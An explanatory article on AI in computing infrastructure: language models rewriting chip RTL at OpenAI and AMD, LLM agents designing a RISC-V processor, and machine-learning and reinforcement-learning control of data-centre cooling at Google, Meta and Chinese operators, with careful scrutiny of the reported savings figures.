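OpenAI designed the chip with this kind of programming in mind. Jalapeño is hard for people to program well because its cores rely on fetching data from memory at the right moment. Shan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI accepted this difficulty because Codex can do the tedious work of finding the best timing. If they are right, AI influenced the chip's architecture even though it did not design it.

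### AMD's processors

AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, and its circuits are a harder test because its engineers have refined them over many generations. OpenAI's models rewrote the register-transfer level (RTL) code for important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com, OpenAI reports that PPA (power, performance and area) improved by up to 14%, and that the project took less than five months, for work that normally takes about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip design it recently sent for manufacturing and is saving others for future versions. On blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the improvement was below 10%.

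A single percentage for PPA is hard to interpret because it combines three quantities. If the score is performance divided by power and by area, a block that runs 3% faster with 5% less power and 5% less area scores 1.03 / (0.95 × 0.95) = 1.14, or 14% better. A block that uses 12% less power, with no change in speed or area, would also score 14% better, but customers would notice very different things. The 14% is also the best result among several blocks, so the average must be lower, and the gain for the whole GPU lower still unless the models improved every block equally.

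AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than the percentage. A faulty circuit in a flagship GPU would be extremely expensive, so AMD's engineers must have trusted the checks. They also had good synthesis tools and a mature design, so it is unlikely that the models found only what the tools would have found anyway, as happened in the TPU case. The comparison with a year of normal progress is weaker evidence because it depends on OpenAI's and AMD's judgement of what the engineers would have achieved.

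### A short test that favoured the slower processor

An equivalence checker can rule out wrong results, but it doesn't show whether a redesigned processor will stay fast. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) describe in unusual detail how language-model agents at the University of Tokyo turned a very simple processor into one that handles up to three instructions at a time and can execute them out of order. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, and approved the work, while the agents wrote and tested the RTL.

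The agents checked their changes by comparing the result of every completed instruction with a software model of what the processor should do. They could not just prove the new circuit identical to the old one, because the changes went well beyond rewriting an adder. They measured speed with CoreMark, a standard benchmark that repeats the same mix of small tasks.

One candidate had a better system for guessing which instructions would come next. In a quick test of 10 CoreMark iterations, it needed fewer clock cycles than the existing design. The full benchmark of 8,000 iterations gave the opposite result:

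| Part of the run | Clock cycles compared with the existing design |
|---|---|
| Iterations 2–237 | −2.62% |
| Iterations 239–2,000 | +10.29% |
| All 8,000 iterations | +9.98% |

At iteration 238, the candidate processor suddenly slowed down and stayed slower. Its early savings would have kept it ahead in total until roughly iteration 300, so even a test 20 times as long as the quick one would have led to choosing the wrong design.

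The cause was a predictor in the processor that decides when a load (reading from memory) must wait for earlier stores (writing to memory). If a load runs too early and gets outdated data, the processor has to repeat it. After a repeat, the predictor recorded that the load should wait next time. It could change that record only after another repeat, but a load that always waited never had to be repeated. The load therefore kept waiting every time, taking up a place that other memory instructions could have used. The results were still correct, so correctness tests would not have found the problem.

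An agent traced the fault by recording the processor's internal state for each iteration. In a 400-iteration run, deleting the note after a repeat eliminated the sudden slowdown. The agent in charge then chose a permanent fix that needed no extra storage.

Simulating all 8,000 iterations takes almost four hours, which makes a shorter test tempting. Itoh and Kadomoto instead used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure by loading a file. Fitting a new processor onto the FPGA and running the full benchmark took 24.5 minutes, 9.6 times faster than simulation on a single processor thread. Most of that time went into producing the file, and loading it and running the benchmark took only about 27 seconds. The agents rejected the slower candidate after two runs on the FPGA, more than three hours before the simulation confirmed the result.

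The agents' finished processor scored 5.61 CoreMark iterations per second for each megahertz of clock speed, up from 1.36 for the starting design and 12% above NaxRiscv, a published open-source processor. This score leaves out differences in clock speed, and NaxRiscv is about 6% faster overall because it runs at 155 MHz instead of 130. It also uses less than half as much of the FPGA's logic. The agents' design therefore does not beat the best human one on every measure, though the comparison is rough because NaxRiscv's developers used a faster grade of FPGA and different memory.

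### Selling the search loop

OpenAI and AMD could run this loop because they had the RTL, the models and the design tools in one project. Two ventures hope to offer something similar to other chip companies. Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants to extend automation from layout to chip design as a whole. Its name refers to the idea that AI could design better chips, which developers could then use to train better AI.

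OpenAI and Synopsys have announced a joint product called GPT-Synopsys, with a promise to "revolutionize" chip design (Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*). The combination makes sense because a language model can propose rewrites far faster than engineers can check them by hand, and Synopsys already sells much of the chip industry the synthesis tools and equivalence checkers that score and check them.

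A customer would have to judge such a product by what it adds to its existing tools. The simplest test would be to give the ordinary synthesis tool the same computing time on the original RTL, take both versions to a finished layout, and compare the results. The customer would also have to let a language model read its RTL, which chip companies guard closely.

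## Google's control of data-centre cooling

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre has to remove it as fast as the servers produce it. Google has used machine learning for cooling since 2014. Its first neural network only predicted how efficiently a site would run. A later system recommended settings to the operators, and the next version changed the settings itself every five minutes.

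### How a data centre removes heat

The heat passes through air and water on its way outside. In a typical large data centre, as Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, this happens roughly as follows:

1. Servers stand in rows between alternating cold and hot aisles. They take in air from the cold aisle and blow it out, heated, into the hot aisle.
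2. Air handling units blow the hot air over pipes of cold water and return it to the cold aisle. Each unit has a fan that controls the flow of air and a valve that controls the flow of water.
3. Pumps carry the warmed water to the cooling plant, where it usually passes its heat to a second loop of water.
4. The second loop runs through cooling towers outdoors, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest.

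Evaporation can cool water only to about the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. Cooling towers may be enough on a cool, dry day, but on a hot, humid day the plant also needs chillers, large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity to move heat from colder water to warmer water.

Operators can change how many chillers, cooling towers and pumps run, how fast the pumps and fans turn, and the target water temperatures (setpoints). The best value for one setting depends on the others. A fan's power use grows with the cube of its speed, so two tower fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed but use only 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 of the power. Running more towers at lower fan speeds therefore often saves energy.

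Chillers are different because they become inefficient when they have little to do. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, looked at this in mild weather at a plant that cools a commercial site. When it needed about 200 tons of cooling, two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less. (A ton of cooling removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat.)

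The towers and chillers also affect each other. Suppose running the tower fans faster on a hot day takes an extra 30 kilowatts, but the colder water cuts the chillers' power use by 50. The change saves 20 kilowatts, but on a day when the chillers are off, it may waste 30. Operators can't try every combination of settings, and the best one changes with the weather and the servers' workload, so most plants follow fixed rules based on physics and experience.

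### Power usage effectiveness

The standard measure of a data centre's efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total energy used by the data centre / energy used by its computing equipment

A PUE of 1.12 means that for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, the site uses another 0.12 for cooling, electrical losses and everything else. This extra energy, PUE − 1, is the overhead. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1, the lowest possible value.

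Companies differ in what they count as overhead. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* includes substations, offices, and staff cafeterias and gyms in overhead. The company wrote in 2013 that it could have reported 1.06 or less, instead of 1.12, by leaving such things out.

A lower PUE doesn't always mean lower energy use. Servers have their own fans, which normally count as computing equipment. If the air handling units slow down and the servers' fans speed up to compensate, the PUE can fall while total energy use stays the same or rises. Evaporating more water can also reduce the PUE, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, so a site may use less electricity but more water.

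### Predicting PUE

Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-centre team, started the company's first model as a "20 percent project", Google's name for work outside an employee's official job (Kava, 2014, *Better data centers through machine learning*).

In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao (2014) used a neural network with five hidden layers of 50 units each to predict PUE. Of its 19 inputs, two describe the computing load, six the weather, and eleven the cooling equipment, such as the number of chillers running and the speed of the pumps. Gao trained the network on 70% of 184,435 records, taken every five minutes over about two years of operation.

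On test data, the network's PUE predictions were off by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. At a PUE of 1.10, this is an error of 0.4% in total energy but 4% in the overhead, the only part that better cooling can reduce. The test was also easier than a real forecast. Gao shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets, so many test records were taken five minutes before or after a training record.

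Gao used the network to look for better settings. It predicted that warming the water supplied to the server floor by 3°F (1.7°C) would lower the PUE by about 0.005. Google tried this for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half of earlier data, using only periods with similar weather and server load. The PUE fell by about the predicted amount when the towers were working alone, but not when the chillers were on, because the towers were already running at full capacity.

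In another case, an electrical upgrade forced Google to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days. Staff used simulations with the network and their knowledge of the site to choose settings that lowered the PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous ones. The network also helped staff find gas meters that reported in the wrong units, because the measured PUE was well above the prediction whenever the site burned natural gas.

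### Recommending settings

By 2016 researchers from DeepMind had joined the work. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three ensembles, or groups of networks trained to make the same prediction. One predicted the average future PUE, and the other two predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system could therefore look for settings with a low predicted PUE and reject any that would make the building too hot or disturb the air pressure. DeepMind's patent on the method, whose first claim appears in RPX's *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, describes checking every combination of settings against each operating limit separately.

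The operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, although some early coverage gave a different impression. For example, Data Center Knowledge's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016) reported that the system controlled about 120 variables.

Google tested the system in a live data centre. It consistently reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15%. These two figures imply that cooling made up 15/40, or 37.5%, of the overhead. Evans and Gao don't give the site's PUE, but Google's average that year was 1.12. At a site with that average, the change would look like this, per unit of computing energy:

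| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| Cooling | 0.045 | 0.027 | −40% |
| Other overhead | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0% |
| Total overhead | 0.120 | 0.102 | −15% |
| Total energy (PUE) | 1.120 | 1.102 | −1.6% |

The data centre's total energy use therefore falls by about 1.6%. Several news reports confused the overhead with the total. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 15% reduction in overall energy use, and ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* made the same mistake. A 15% cut in total energy would have lowered the PUE from 1.12 to 0.95, but PUE cannot fall below 1. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Bloomberg that the system had cut power use by "several percentage points". Even at the least efficient site Google reported in early 2016, with a PUE of 1.24, a 15% cut in overhead would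 have saved only 2.9%.

The evidence for the 40% figure is thin. Evans and Gao show a graph of one typical day, on which the PUE drops when the system's recommendations are switched on and rises again when they are switched off. This is good evidence that the system had an effect, but it doesn't show the average saving over a year. The post gives no details of the baseline, the length of the test or any correction for the weather.

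Google planned to use the system more widely. A 15% cut in overhead at every site would have lowered the company's average PUE from 1.12 to about 1.10. The twelve-month average stayed at 1.12 until the autumn of 2017, then fell to 1.11 at the end of that year. Google publishes the average to only two decimal places, so a smaller gain may not have shown up, but the saving at the test site had not spread to the whole company within a year.

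### Changing settings automatically

Operators told Google that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a new version that does this itself, which Google had installed in several data centres. Every five minutes, it goes through these steps:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
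2. Neural networks running in Google's cloud predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that meets the safety limits.
4. It sends the settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again and then applies them.

A mistake could overheat thousands of servers, so Google added eight safety measures:

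- **Uncertainty estimation.** The system calculates how confident it is in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- **Two-layer verification.** The cloud system checks an action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks it against its own.
- **Continuous monitoring.** Google checks all the time that the plant stays within its limits.
- **Automatic failover.** If the AI system breaks a limit, the plant switches to a neutral state.
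- **Smooth transfer.** The plant makes this switch gradually, since sudden changes could cause problems of their own.
- **Constant communication.** The cloud system and the data centre stay in contact, which presumably lets the site react if the connection fails.
- **Backup rules.** The plant's ordinary rules can take over whenever the AI system is off.
- **Human override.** Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and their commands take priority.

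Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

The system improved cooling efficiency by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. Google measured efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, so a plant that had used 0.50 kilowatts per ton would use 0.35 after a 30% improvement. If cooling made up the same share of energy as in the table above, a 30% improvement would save about 1.2% of a data centre's total energy.

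Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But the baseline was each plant's historical performance, and they don't say how they allowed for changes in weather or equipment. Software improvements may have helped too. The 30% can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2016, because the 40% came from a test at one site where the operators could use a wider range of settings.

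Some of the savings came from strategies that people could understand and copy. The earlier system had taught operators to spread the cooling load over more equipment, which is consistent with the cube law for fans. The new one used winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

### Model-predictive control

Lazic and colleagues, also at Google, used a simpler approach to control the fans and valves of the air handling units on a server floor, leaving the chillers and towers alone. Until then, each unit had its own controller, which reacted to nearby sensors. Since these controllers worked independently, some units could do very little while others ran at full power to compensate.

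Their method, model-predictive control, uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead. It carries out only the first step of the plan, measures the result and makes a new plan. For example, suppose a cold aisle is at 25.4°C and should be at 25.0°C. In a very simple model, the temperature after 30 seconds might be

new temperature = old temperature + 0.6 − 0.01 × fan speed in percent

At 60% speed, the temperature stays the same. The controller could run the fan at 100% for one step, or at 80% for two, before returning to 60%. Both plans bring the aisle to 25.0°C within a minute, but the second uses about 16% less fan energy over that minute because of the cube law, so the controller sets the fan to 80%. If the servers then become busier and the temperature falls only to 25.3°C, not the expected 25.2°C, the next plan starts from 25.3°C. Errors in the model therefore do less harm than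 if the controller followed the original plan to the end.

The real model works in the same way but has many more variables. It predicts temperatures and air pressures from their last five measurements, taken 30 seconds apart, and from recent fan speeds, valve positions, server power and water temperatures. The model is linear, so doubling a change in fan speed doubles its predicted effect. Each predicted measurement depends only on nearby equipment, and similar parts of the floor share the same coefficients, which greatly reduces the number of coefficients the model has to learn.

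Every 30 seconds, the controller plans the fan speeds and valve positions for all the units over the next few steps, about 1,200 values in total. It chooses the values that minimise the squared deviations from the target temperatures and pressures plus the squared use of fans and water.

To collect data for the model, Lazic and colleagues changed every fan speed and valve position at random for three hours. They kept each one within a range that past data showed to be safe, and limited how much it could change at once. They compared the resulting controller with two others that had the same kind of model but different training data, running each for about a day:

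| Training data | Average cost under comparable conditions |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes | 110.2 |
| 1 week of ordinary operation | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of control by the model itself, without random changes | 140.4 |

The week of ordinary operation contained 56 times as much data, but the resulting controller cost 7% more to run. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the data showed little about the effects of changing a setting.

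Lazic and colleagues then compared a day of model-predictive control with a week of the old controllers. The new controller minimises a score that only approximates real costs. When both systems controlled the same temperature, the average score fell by 17.9%, from 142.2 to 116.7, while the cost in money fell by 6%. The monetary saving rose to about 9% when the new controller regulated the temperature in the cold aisles directly, which the old ones didn't do. With cool water and a light server load, the old controllers had the lower score. The 9% is a share of the cost of cooling the server floor, which excludes the chillers and towers, and a single day is too short for a precise estimate.

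Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, give the 17.9% as a cost reduction without mentioning the smaller saving in money. They also wrongly write that Lazic and colleagues criticised DeepMind's 40% figure for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues don't mention the 40%. They cite only Gao's 2014 paper, as evidence that machine learning can improve PUE, and call their own work complementary. The objection itself is fair, because Google announced the 40% in a blog post without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

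### Two commercial buildings

The best-documented test of Google's approach took place outside its data centres. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They describe their algorithm as similar to the one in Google's 2018 system. These sites were harder to control than data centres in some ways, because the demand for cooling changed with the number of people inside and the system had to coordinate several chillers.

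Every five minutes, the system generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that satisfy 59 fixed rules. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that must stay within limits, such as temperatures and flow rates. The system discards combinations likely to break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

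Suppose the networks predict 500 kilowatts for combination A, with a standard deviation of 40 across their predictions, and 510 for combination B, with a standard deviation of 5. If the penalty is one standard deviation, A scores 540 and B scores 515, so the system picks B. Occasionally the system explores by subtracting the uncertainty instead. A then scores 460 and B 505, so A becomes the more likely choice. Trying A provides data about a setting for which the networks' predictions are uncertain, which improves later predictions.

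Luo and colleagues also found that records of ordinary operation were poor training data. The old controller had kept many settings the same, so networks trained on its records based their predictions on the weather and the building's load, and the settings had almost no effect. A controller can't choose good settings with such a model. The researchers cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and tested whether the predictions changed sensibly when a setting changed. Eventually they trained the networks only on data from the new system's own control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

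The new system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and each test lasted three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new system saved about 9% of the chiller plant's energy at the university and about 13% at the commercial complex, and it met the limits about as often as the old controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same savings for the two sites.

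This is a much better comparison than Google published for its own data centres. The baseline was also stronger than usual, because engineers had tuned Trane's controller before the test. But people contributed a good deal to the new system. For instance, they wrote the rules that set how many chillers to run, because a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The tests were too short to show how much of the saving came from the networks rather than such rules.

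The savings were largest in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days with high demand, the equipment was running close to its limits, so the system had few options. The savings also grew during the test, as they had in Google's data centres, where they rose from 12% to 30%. Luo and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the growth in their test: more training data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. Google's increase, too, may not be due to more training data alone.

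### Whether Google's systems used reinforcement learning

People often describe the 2016 and 2018 systems as reinforcement learning. Data Centre Magazine (2026), for example, wrote that the models Google introduced in 2016 learned their control strategies this way. The idea may come from Hassabis, who said in 2016 that the system used a technique similar to the one in DeepMind's Atari-playing software, a well-known example of reinforcement learning.

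Google's two announcements don't use the term "reinforcement learning". They describe neural networks that predict the results of different settings and a program that picks the settings with the best predicted result. In 2016, people carried out the program's recommendations, and the networks learned to predict measurements rather than to earn a reward.

It is harder to tell whether the 2018 system used reinforcement learning. In their patent application, *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities*, Gao and Gamble (2022) mention reinforcement learning as one example of how to train the network, but this doesn't show that Google trained it that way. Luo and colleagues call their own, similar algorithm reinforcement learning. Their networks learn how a setting affects energy use over a period of time, and the system retrains them every day on the results of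 its own decisions. If the 2018 system did the same, it can also be called reinforcement learning.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the cooling control in the two commercial buildings as reinforcement learning, but leaves out Google's data centres until a public primary source confirms that they used it. The disagreement is partly about terminology, as Lazic and colleagues call their method both model-predictive control and model-based reinforcement learning. The method learns a model from experience and uses that model to choose actions, so both terms apply.

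### What is left to save at Google

In its 2026 figures, Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 over the previous twelve months and 1.08 in the latest quarter. It gives the industry average as 1.56.

Most of Google's improvement came before these systems. Its average PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, mainly through measures such as keeping hot and cold air apart and using outside conditions to cool water without chillers. This cut the overhead by 43%, even though Google began counting more things as overhead during those years. The average has since fallen to 1.09, which cut the remaining overhead by 25%. Google doesn't say how much of that came from machine learning rather than new buildings and equipment.

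Little energy remains to be saved at a PUE of 1.09, where removing the whole overhead would reduce total energy use by 8.3%. If cooling still makes up 37.5% of the overhead, another 40% cut in cooling energy would reduce the overhead by 15% and total energy use by only about 1.2%. The same cuts would save 5.4% of the total at a data centre with the industry's average PUE of 1.56.

Plants with simpler controls may also waste more energy. Jadhav and Liu studied the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the pumps in one cooling loop ran at fixed seasonal speeds. On average, they moved 2.9 times as much water as safe cooling required. In a simulation based on a year of data, adjusting the flow and water temperature saved 27.8% of the cooling system's energy, even with limits on how quickly the equipment could change. Jadhav and Liu used a physical model and an ordinary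 optimisation program, so large savings in cooling energy don't always require a neural network.

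## Cooling control by reinforcement learning at other operators

Reinforcement learning usually finds good actions by trying many bad ones, which would overheat the servers in a working data centre. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) notes that thousands of trial episodes are impractical when each one covers a full year of running a building. Google limited its live experiments to settings it considered safe. Meta trains its controller in a simulator instead, and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained theirs entirely on old operating records.

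### Meta's simulator

Meta cools most of its data centres with outdoor air. The air enters on the upper floor, where the plant mixes it with warm exhaust if it is too cold and adds mist if it is too hot or too dry. A wall of fans then pushes it down to the servers. Moving more air than the servers need wastes fan energy, and on hot or dry days it also wastes water.

A statistical model trained on sensor records predicts ordinary conditions well, but it may fail in weather that the records don't contain. A detailed simulation of the airflow can handle new conditions but runs slowly. Meta chose a compromise, a simulator that uses equations for the heat entering and leaving each room or row of servers. Engineers enter the building's geometry and materials, the efficiency of the equipment and the existing control rules. The simulator then calculates temperatures, air pressures and energy use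 from the weather, server load and settings over time.

Meta tested the simulator on a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature stayed below freezing for ten days and fell to −19°C. The simulator started from the conditions at midnight on 7 February and ran for 15 days. It received only the outdoor conditions, the server load and the settings for temperature and airflow. Its predictions for the temperature of the air supplied to the servers were off by 0.3°C on average. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 0.7°C.

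The test was easier than it sounds, because the plant's own controls hold the supply air close to a target temperature and the simulator had that target. Meta does not report the error for fan energy or water use, which the controller has to reduce.

The controller learns in the simulator as follows:

1. It takes a real situation from the records, consisting of sensor readings for the outdoor air, the supply air, the cold and hot aisles, and the servers' power use. This is the state.
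2. It tries different airflow settings in the simulator. The airflow setting is its only action.
3. It calculates a reward for each setting, based on energy and water use. The aim is to save both without letting the cold aisle warm up too much or hot air leak back into it.
4. It adds the best combinations of situation and setting to its training data and retrains the policy on them.

Meta can also simulate weather that a site has never had, and new buildings that have no records yet.

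In 2021 Meta let the policy set the airflow directly in one data-centre region. Over the next couple of years, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average and the site used 4% less water, while temperatures stayed within their limits. The energy saving is plausible because, by the cube law for fans, moving only about 7% less air would save 20% of the energy (0.93³ ≈ 0.80). The baseline was the existing control system, using a simple rule with a few inputs. Meta doesn't explain how it corrected for differences in weather and server load. It has since started to introduce the method at its other data centres.

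### Learning from old records

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used no simulator. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of records, each of which contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. From these, a neural network learns the value of each action, which is the total reward it should lead to:

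value of an action = reward now + 0.99 × value of the policy's next action

The policy's next action may not occur in the records, and the network may then overestimate its value. Suppose the old controller always ran the fans at 70–90% of full speed. Within this range, the records show that slower fans save energy and the servers stay cool. The records contain no data for 40%, so the network may extend the trend and give 40% a very high value, which leads the policy to choose it.

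An ordinary reinforcement-learning system would try 40%, measure the rising temperature and correct its estimate of the action's value. An offline system can't do this, and the overestimate also raises the estimated value of every action that leads to the same situation. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 1 at each step can grow to a total error of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions. But cooling records cover few actions, as Google's researchers had also found, so such a policy can hardly improve on the old controller. Zhan and colleagues also penalise distance from the recorded actions, but they add a model of the room's physics that lets the policy move somewhat further from them.

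The model treats the room as a network of sensors and cooling units. It connects neighbouring sensors with each other and each cooling unit with the sensors it affects. One part of the model predicts the change from the present state to the next. Another part starts from the next state and calculates the change back. Basic physical laws have the same form whether time runs forwards or backwards, which physicists call time-reversal symmetry. Zhan and colleagues use this idea to penalise any mismatch between the two parts:

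penalty = (forward change + reverse change)²

For example, if the first part predicts that the cold aisle will warm by 0.5°C, the second should calculate a change of −0.5°C, which makes the penalty zero. If it calculates −0.2°C, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. The real model compares compressed descriptions of the whole room, not single temperatures. The rule requires only that the two parts describe the same change, not that heat flow from cold to hot.

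During training, the policy maximises the value of its actions minus two penalties, one for distance from the recorded actions and one for this mismatch. It can therefore choose an unrecorded setting if the value is high enough and the two parts of the model roughly agree. A large mismatch is a sign that the model's prediction is unreliable, but the two parts can also agree because they make the same mistake. However, on a test system with 22 servers, the controller saved more energy with the symmetry rule than without it.

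The policy takes about 80 measurements as input and sets the fan speed and water valve of every cooling unit, a total of 22 settings in a room with 11 units. The reward falls as the cube of each fan speed, each valve opening and the cold-aisle temperatures increase. Before weighting, the temperature penalty for each cold-aisle sensor is ln(1 + e^(T − 25)), where T is the temperature in °C and 25 is the limit. The penalty is 0.007 at 20°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C. Cooling an aisle below 20°C therefore reduces the penalty by almost nothing, while the penalty starts to rise before the aisle reaches the limit.

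### Two server rooms in China

Zhan and colleagues installed the system in two rooms of a commercial data centre that hosts a large Chinese video-sharing website. The training data covered 20 months in Room A and 15 months in Room B, recorded every five minutes. The operator first let the system control four cooling units in each room, then six, and finally all 10 or 11. The system ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, and no cold aisle exceeded its temperature limit.

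The researchers report energy savings of 14–21%. They measured the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of the electricity used by the servers:

| | Old controllers | New system, all units | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.32% | 3.40% | 21% |
| Room B | 6.04% | 4.85% | 20% |

These are the best results, but they come from a weak comparison. The old controllers' figures come from seven and a half hours in May, while the new system's come from one day in November for Room A and just over two days in the autumn for Room B. In a longer and more convincing test in Room B, the new system controlled four cooling units for 14 days, and the old controllers then ran them for the next 14. The units used less energy under the new system at every level of server load.

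On the small test system, two other learning methods, one of them also offline, let the cold aisle get too warm, while the new system never did. Zhan and colleagues could not try the other methods in the real data centre, because a temperature violation there would have affected a customer's servers.

### Fan energy, cooling energy and facility energy

The 21% saving applies only to the measured cooling units, which in Room A used 4.3% as much electricity as the servers. That figure excludes the chillers, pumps and towers that supply the cold water. For every 100 kilowatt-hours used by the servers, the system saved 0.92 kilowatt-hours, or about 0.9% of the energy used by the servers and cooling units together. In Room B, it saved about 1.1%. The saving as a share of the whole data centre's energy must be smaller. Zhan and colleagues write that cooling takes 30–40% of a typical data centre's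 energy, but multiplying that share by 21% would overstate the saving at about 7% of the total.

Suppose a site uses 100 kilowatt-hours, of which the fans take 4, the rest of the cooling system 12, and the servers and everything else 84. "20% savings" could then mean very different amounts:

| What falls by 20% | Energy saved |
|---|---|
| Fan energy | 0.8 kWh |
| Cooling energy | 3.2 kWh |
| Facility energy | 20 kWh |

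At this site, a 20% cut in fan energy saves only as much as a 5% cut in cooling energy. Meta's 20% refers to supply fans, Google's 40% to all cooling energy, and Zhan and colleagues' 14–21% to the cooling units inside two rooms, so the controllers cannot be ranked by these figures. Cooling's share of total energy also varies between sites. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that cooling takes 7–30% of a data centre's energy, so the same percentage cut in cooling energy could save four times as much of the total at one site as at another.

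A narrow measurement can also miss energy use that a controller shifts elsewhere. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, counted fans, pumps, chillers and towers together. Their controller used colder water, which increased the chillers' power use but saved more in the pumps and fans, for an overall saving of 4.09%. Zhan and colleagues' controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could also increase the chillers' power use. They found no noticeable change in the water temperature or the speed of the chilled-water pumps, but they don't report the chillers' energy use.

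Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, found the same problem across the field. They cite a review in which reported savings range from 5% to 90% for simple rules of thumb and from 2% to 89% for machine learning. These ranges overlap almost completely and mix different baselines and measures of energy.

### Liquid cooling

New AI servers pack so much computing power into a small space that they are difficult to cool with air. Operators increasingly use liquid cooling, in which pumps send water or another coolant close to the chips. The controller then sets the coolant's temperature, its flow rate and how much goes to each group of servers, instead of balancing fans against the air temperature in an aisle.

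In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) extended a model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system to build a simulator for testing such controllers. One kind of controller sets the water temperature at the cooling towers and is rewarded for lower power use. Another sets the coolant temperature, pump flow and valves in each server cabinet and is rewarded for cooler servers. They compared these controllers with a set of rules based on an industry guideline.

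In a simulated system with five cabinets, reinforcement learning kept the servers between 20°C and 40°C 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% under rule-based control. It also reduced the towers' average power from 237 to 207 kilowatts (13%). Most of the improvement depended on controlling the parts together. When the researchers replaced only the rules for the towers, power use rose to 246 kilowatts. When they replaced only the cabinet rules and left out the valves, the servers were in that temperature range only 64.9% of the time.

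The result also depended on the training algorithm. With a different one, the same design saved only 5% of the towers' power. The rules were not a strong baseline, since they missed the target range almost a quarter of the time.

Naug and colleagues then trained language models to imitate the reinforcement-learning controller and explain its decisions. The best model beat the original controller in the simulator, but its explanations were less reliable. In one example, an expert agreed with the model's reason for raising the coolant temperature but found no explanation for how it had divided the coolant among the servers.

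### What Frontier could still save

Liquid-cooled systems can be so efficient that better control would save little energy. Frontier's computers draw about 12 megawatts on average, and its PUE is about 1.05, so everything apart from computing takes less than 5% of its energy.

Two 2026 studies estimated Frontier's remaining waste from its 2023 records and reached very different answers. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, trained a model to predict the power used by cooling and other support equipment. They counted any use above the prediction as waste, which came to 85 megawatt-hours over the year. They estimated that small changes to the coolant's temperature and flow could have saved up to 82 megawatt-hours. After strict checks, the estimate fell to 13 megawatt-hours, worth about $800.

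However, prediction errors alone could produce the 85 megawatt-hours. The model was off by about 0.0206 megawatts on average and was too low about as often as too high. If underestimates made up half of that error, they would add up to 0.0103 × 8,312 ≈ 86 megawatt-hours over the 8,312 hours of data, even if the plant wasted nothing. The model was also trained on the plant's records, so it would treat constant pumping of too much water as normal.

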